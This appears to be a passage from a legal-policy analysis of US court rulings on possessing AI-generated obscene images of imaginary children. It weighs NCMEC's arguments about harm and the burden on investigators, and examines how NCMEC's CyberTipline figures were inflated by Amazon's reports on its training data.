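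The government also won two Eighth Circuit cases. In *United States v. Buie* (2019), the court rejected a facial challenge, a claim that the law is invalid in general and not just on one defendant's facts. A facial challenge on free-speech grounds normally succeeds only if a law is unconstitutional in a substantial number of its applications. Section 1466A has many lawful applications, including most cases of distribution, so it can survive a facial challenge and still be unconstitutional when prosecutors apply it to someone like Anderegg.

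*United States v. Seaton* (2025) involved a hand-drawn cartoon on the defendant's computer. In March 2026, his lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction, stressing that the cartoon depicted "no real or real looking person" (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). But he was convicted of possessing the drawing with intent to distribute it, which falls outside the private possession that *Stanley* protects. None of these decisions directly contradicts *Anderegg*, because none rested on a defendant simply keeping an obscene image at home.

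### NCMEC's expectation of equal treatment

Peterson had dismissed Anderegg's possession charge about two months before DeLaune told Senator Welch that NCMEC expected the courts to treat real and AI-made depictions equally. Her answer was already out of date as a description of the courts' rulings, though NCMEC could still reasonably hope that a higher court would disagree with Peterson, since an appeal was pending.

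NCMEC's expectation has held up better outside the home. No court in these cases has ruled that a person may distribute obscene AI-generated images of children, or send them to a child, because the children in them are imaginary. Inside the home, however, the Seventh Circuit has now drawn the distinction between real and imaginary children that NCMEC hoped courts would not draw. Congress can't simply undo that ruling by amending the statute, because it rests on the First Amendment. The ENFORCE Act concerns penalties and would not change the ruling.

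The Supreme Court could remove the obstacle, and two of the three appeals judges wrote separately that they would welcome its guidance. *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), a post on the AI law blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, said the case would probably reach the Court. Calvert's *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) argued in November that the ruling showed why the justices need to clarify obscenity and child pornography law. The Court often agrees to hear a case when a lower court has held a federal statute unconstitutional, even in part.

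As of early December 2026, there seem to have been no reports that the government had sought a rehearing or Supreme Court review. The usual 90 days for petitioning the Supreme Court ended on 23 November, but a justice can extend the deadline by up to 60 days, so the government may not have given up. If it has, the issue could still reach the Court through another defendant's case, or through Anderegg's if a jury convicts him of production.

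## Do NCMEC's reasons reach images of children who do not exist?

If the Supreme Court reconsiders home possession, the government will have to explain how an obscene picture of an imaginary child harms real children. NCMEC gave its fullest list of harms in March 2024, in Shehan's testimony to a subcommittee of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability. Some of those harms fall on the child in the picture, so they cannot justify a ban on pictures that show no real child. Wholly synthetic images could also cause other harms on the list, but the courts have rejected each of these that the government has offered as a justification.

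### Harms to the child in the picture

Shehan wrote that offenders were using AI to make new abuse images of survivors, who already know that recordings of their childhood abuse still circulate. He described boys who had turned classmates' photographs into nude images. He also warned about sextortion, or blackmail with sexual images. Offenders used to have to trick a child into sending such an image, but can now make one from an ordinary photograph on social media.

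There is good evidence that these things happen. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a figure of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM since 2023. *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender* (Coffren, 2025) counts 75 reports from the public in the first half of 2025 of offenders using AI for financial sextortion.

But these victims are real, and the law can protect them without banning wholly synthetic images. The morphing clause already covers sexually explicit images of identifiable children, and blackmail is a crime whether or not the picture is genuine. Congress could try to fill any gap, such as a nude picture that a classmate makes and keeps, with an offence limited to identifiable children.

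It is harder to say whether one of Shehan's concerns applies to images of children who do not exist. He feared that offenders would record the abuse of a real child and then alter the recording with AI so that nobody could identify the victim. Such a recording is plainly illegal, but investigators might mistake it for a wholly synthetic one.

### Grooming, encouragement and the market

Shehan also thought that a growing volume of AI images could further normalise the sexual exploitation of children. The government made a similar argument in *Anderegg*. It also repeated two arguments from *Free Speech Coalition*, that offenders may use synthetic images to groom children and that a ban would help shrink the market for recordings of real abuse. In the opinion on Law.co, Lee answered each argument with what Justice Kennedy wrote for the Supreme Court in 2002.

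Abusers use sexual images to groom children. Congress found in 1996 that computer-made images carried the same risk as real ones, and Lee accepted that photorealistic images might be more dangerous than the cartoons and video games Kennedy had mentioned. Kennedy answered that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults just because children may come across it. This argument is less persuasive for obscene images, which nobody has a right to sell even to adults. But the law can also punish grooming more directly, as with the charge that Anderegg sent obscene matter to a child. A ban on possession would let the police step in earlier, but it would also punish people who would never have shown the images to anyone.

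Kennedy wrote that a mere tendency to encourage crime does not justify banning speech, and that the government had shown only a remote connection between synthetic images and abuse. He left open the possibility that the government could rely on this argument if it showed a "significantly stronger, more direct connection." Lee agreed that this possibility remained, but he compared the government's 2001 and 2025 briefs and concluded that it was repeating its old arguments without adding evidence.

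Lee also reviewed some of the research himself and called the results inconclusive. In 2021 the US Sentencing Commission, which sets federal sentencing guidelines, found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had engaged in other "aggravating conduct" before or during the offence. In 2012 it had reported that, according to most research, viewing such material does not cause people with no other risk factors to commit sex offences. In a 2009 study, Kevin Williams and colleagues could not tell whether deviant fantasies encourage people to act, replay what they have already done, or share a cause with the behaviour, such as a strong sex drive.

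All of this research predates modern image generators. The 43.9% figure describes people who were caught and includes things they did before they had the images, so it cannot show that the images caused anything. Even good evidence about recordings of real abuse might not apply to synthetic images, which some people may use instead of the recordings. This uncertainty weakens the government's case, because the government has to show the connection. It weakens NCMEC's claim about normalising even more, since a change in society's attitudes is harder to measure than a change in one offender's behaviour. *Stanley* also bars the state from controlling what people think in private.

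Kennedy called the market argument "somewhat implausible". He reasoned that if buyers were equally happy with synthetic images, few producers would risk prison by abusing real children. He assumed that people abuse children to supply the market, but many presumably abuse them for other reasons and also record it. Synthetic images would not stop those people, but would not motivate them either, so the government still has little reason to expect that banning such images would reduce real abuse.

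### The burden on investigators

NCMEC's argument about investigators' lost time is better. In its March 2024 blog post, NCMEC wrote that even images that depict no real child strain police resources and "impede identification of real child victims". Shehan explained that analysts and police now have to work out whether there is a child to rescue before they can start looking for one.

In 2002 the government made the related argument that prosecutors would struggle to prove that a picture showed a real child if computers could produce indistinguishable ones. Kennedy replied that the government "may not suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech".

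Justice O'Connor took the problem more seriously because she expected technology to soon make the ban on real material "all but impossible" to enforce. Justice Thomas wrote that the government might then have a compelling interest in a narrow ban. But he thought it was too early for one, because the government could not name a defendant who had been acquitted by claiming that his pictures were computer-generated.

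In an August 2026 concurrence, Lee and Judge Kolar asked for the Supreme Court's guidance. Lee wrote that, according to some experts, the day Thomas foresaw "may have arrived". As evidence of the burden on investigators, he cited Shehan's testimony and quoted NCMEC's blog post. NCMEC's argument did not save the possession charge, but the two judges used it to argue for re-examining the law.

The evidence Lee cited is thin. He referred to "recent data" on an influx of AI images, but Shehan's testimony was more than two years old and gave a figure of 4,700 AI-related reports out of more than 36 million, or about one in 7,700. Shehan called that volume minor and warned only that it could grow enough to strain resources. The blog post includes no measurements to support its claim of a strain. In Lee's summary of the government's case, prosecutors complained that proof was getting harder but did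 not point to acquittals, the evidence Thomas had found missing in 2002.

The worry about telling real images from synthetic ones also fits *Anderegg* poorly, because the government conceded that the charged images depict no actual child. When prosecutors cannot tell, they can use the child pornography statute, which puts the burden on the defendant to prove that no real child was used. That rule is much closer to the narrow law Thomas had in mind than a ban on images that everyone agrees are synthetic.

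An image that stays on someone's computer also takes up nobody's time unless the police search the computer. NCMEC mostly sees images because people upload or send them, and the government can already punish people for distributing obscene ones. A ban on keeping such images at home would reduce the burden mainly by deterring people from making images that would later have spread.

### Abuse images in training data

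In the concurrence, Lee also made an argument that prosecutors had not. Researchers have found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. Lee suggested that the market for synthetic images might therefore affect demand for recordings of real abuse, which developers can use to train their models. That would revive the concern about markets that justified the ban on home possession in *Osborne*. Shehan had cited what was apparently the same discovery, by the Stanford Internet Observatory, but as a reason to regulate AI developers.

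This argument improves on the old market argument because it describes a way synthetic images might depend on real ones, but nobody has yet shown that they do. If developers collected the abuse images by accident while copying large parts of the web, they did not pay anyone to make more. A generator may not need those images either. In Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, a researcher explains that publicly released models were trained on a large amount of explicit material and on pictures of children, and that the two overlapped in some of the training data. A model could presumably combine what it learned from each.

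The argument is stronger against someone who collects abuse images to retrain a generator on them, though that person is already guilty of possessing the originals. It is too broad when applied to ordinary users, because if a few hundred abuse images taint everything a generator produces, they taint its landscapes too. A court would need some reason to think that the training images had contributed to the picture at issue, and Lee acknowledged that the record in *Anderegg* was not good enough to decide such questions.

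### What the CyberTipline figures show

NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 440,419 in the first half of 2025. Coffren gave the Senate the last two figures in December 2025 and described "a 6,343% increase". The rise from 67,000 to 440,419 is about 557%, so she must have used a lower baseline, presumably the first half of 2024.

Most of the reports in the 2025 figure did not concern AI-generated images. The New York Times had put the total for the same six months at 485,000 and said in its headline that such images were flooding the internet. Then in January 2026 Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Bloomberg's article as republished by The Star. Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for matches to known abuse images.

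In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Riana Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the 485,000 reports involved no AI-generated CSAM, because Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed NCMEC about its reporting system, blamed the reporting form as well as Amazon. The form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies ticked for anything from a finished image to a text prompt or an old photograph in a training set. The New York Times had corrected its article after a day to say that the total included attempts to create material, but Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that most of the reports were not about such attempts either.

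Even in her first account, Pfefferkorn overstated what the data showed, because she assumed Amazon's matches were genuine abuse images. In an April letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) said it had reviewed all 1,098,047 training-data reports it made in 2025 and found that 99.6% were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest.

Coffren had told the Senate that the increase was "partially attributable" to a few AI companies that screened for known CSAM, which was true but badly understated. In a footnote, she added that the volume of these matches underscored how many offenders were using AI to exploit children. That does not follow for Amazon, because its files came from the public web, not from its customers. In its defence, NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports contained almost no detail and that NCMEC had learned of the false positives only the week before.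 It also said that it was in the early stages of modernising the reporting system, but that reports could only be as good as the information companies supplied.

NCMEC has since been much more open about the figures. In NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published in March, it divided the 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025 as follows:

| What the reports involved | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training-data reports, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
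| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded image and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users altering CSAM files with AI, without a prompt | over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as chat-based grooming | 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | over 133,000 |

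NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* combines three of these rows into "more than 182,000" reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-generated CSAM. About 96% of those reports involved an existing file that someone uploaded or altered, and many of these files presumably showed real children. Wholly synthetic images are more likely to be among the 7,000, but NCMEC does not say how many of those depicted a real child.

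Other counts suggest that the problem is growing and that companies miss much of it. NCMEC reports in *Generative AI (GAI)* that its staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that sent them had flagged about 11,000. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These figures count images and videos rather than boxes ticked on a form, so they are a better guide to the trend.

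None of this can show that synthetic images lead anyone to abuse a child, which is the connection Kennedy asked for. The figures are more relevant to the burden on investigators, but they measure it poorly. It would be more useful to know how many hours analysts spend on children who turn out not to exist, or how many defendants escape conviction by claiming that a real recording is synthetic, but NCMEC's breakdown includes neither.

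### Objections to a wider ban

Critics raised the *Stanley* problem well before the Seventh Circuit ruled. *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that a state could not ban home possession even of images that met the full *Miller* test. Supporters of a ban can answer that the burden on investigators is one of the "compelling reasons" that *Stanley* left room for. They would need better evidence than the government offered in *Anderegg* to persuade the Supreme Court of that.

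CHILD USA, a child-protection organisation, argues that legislators wrote the existing laws to combat hands-on abuse of real children, which left loopholes for offenders who use AI. This fairly describes how the law developed, but the Supreme Court made the focus on real children a constitutional limit, so legislators cannot treat it as an oversight.

Lawmakers could also get around the missing evidence by basing the law on something other than harm. *The First Amendment and Child Exploitation* (2025), a law review note, argues for basing it on human dignity. This works well for morphed images, which degrade a particular child even if nobody touched her. For a wholly synthetic image, the law would have to protect the dignity of children in general, which a novel or a drawing could also violate. The Supreme Court is also reluctant to create new exceptions to the First Amendment. In *United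 States v. Stevens* (2010), it refused to create one for depictions of animal cruelty and held that courts may not do so simply by weighing the value of speech against its social costs.

A further, practical objection is that a wider criminal law might do little to reduce the number of synthetic images NCMEC has to sort through, unless it deterred people from making them. Pfefferkorn predicted in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that online platforms would report synthetic and real images alike, whatever distinctions prosecutors and courts have to draw. NCMEC could reasonably answer that it wants platforms to report when in doubt, because an image that looks synthetic may show a real child. But then some of the burden comes from platforms reporting as NCMEC wants them to, and it would remain even if every synthetic image were illegal.
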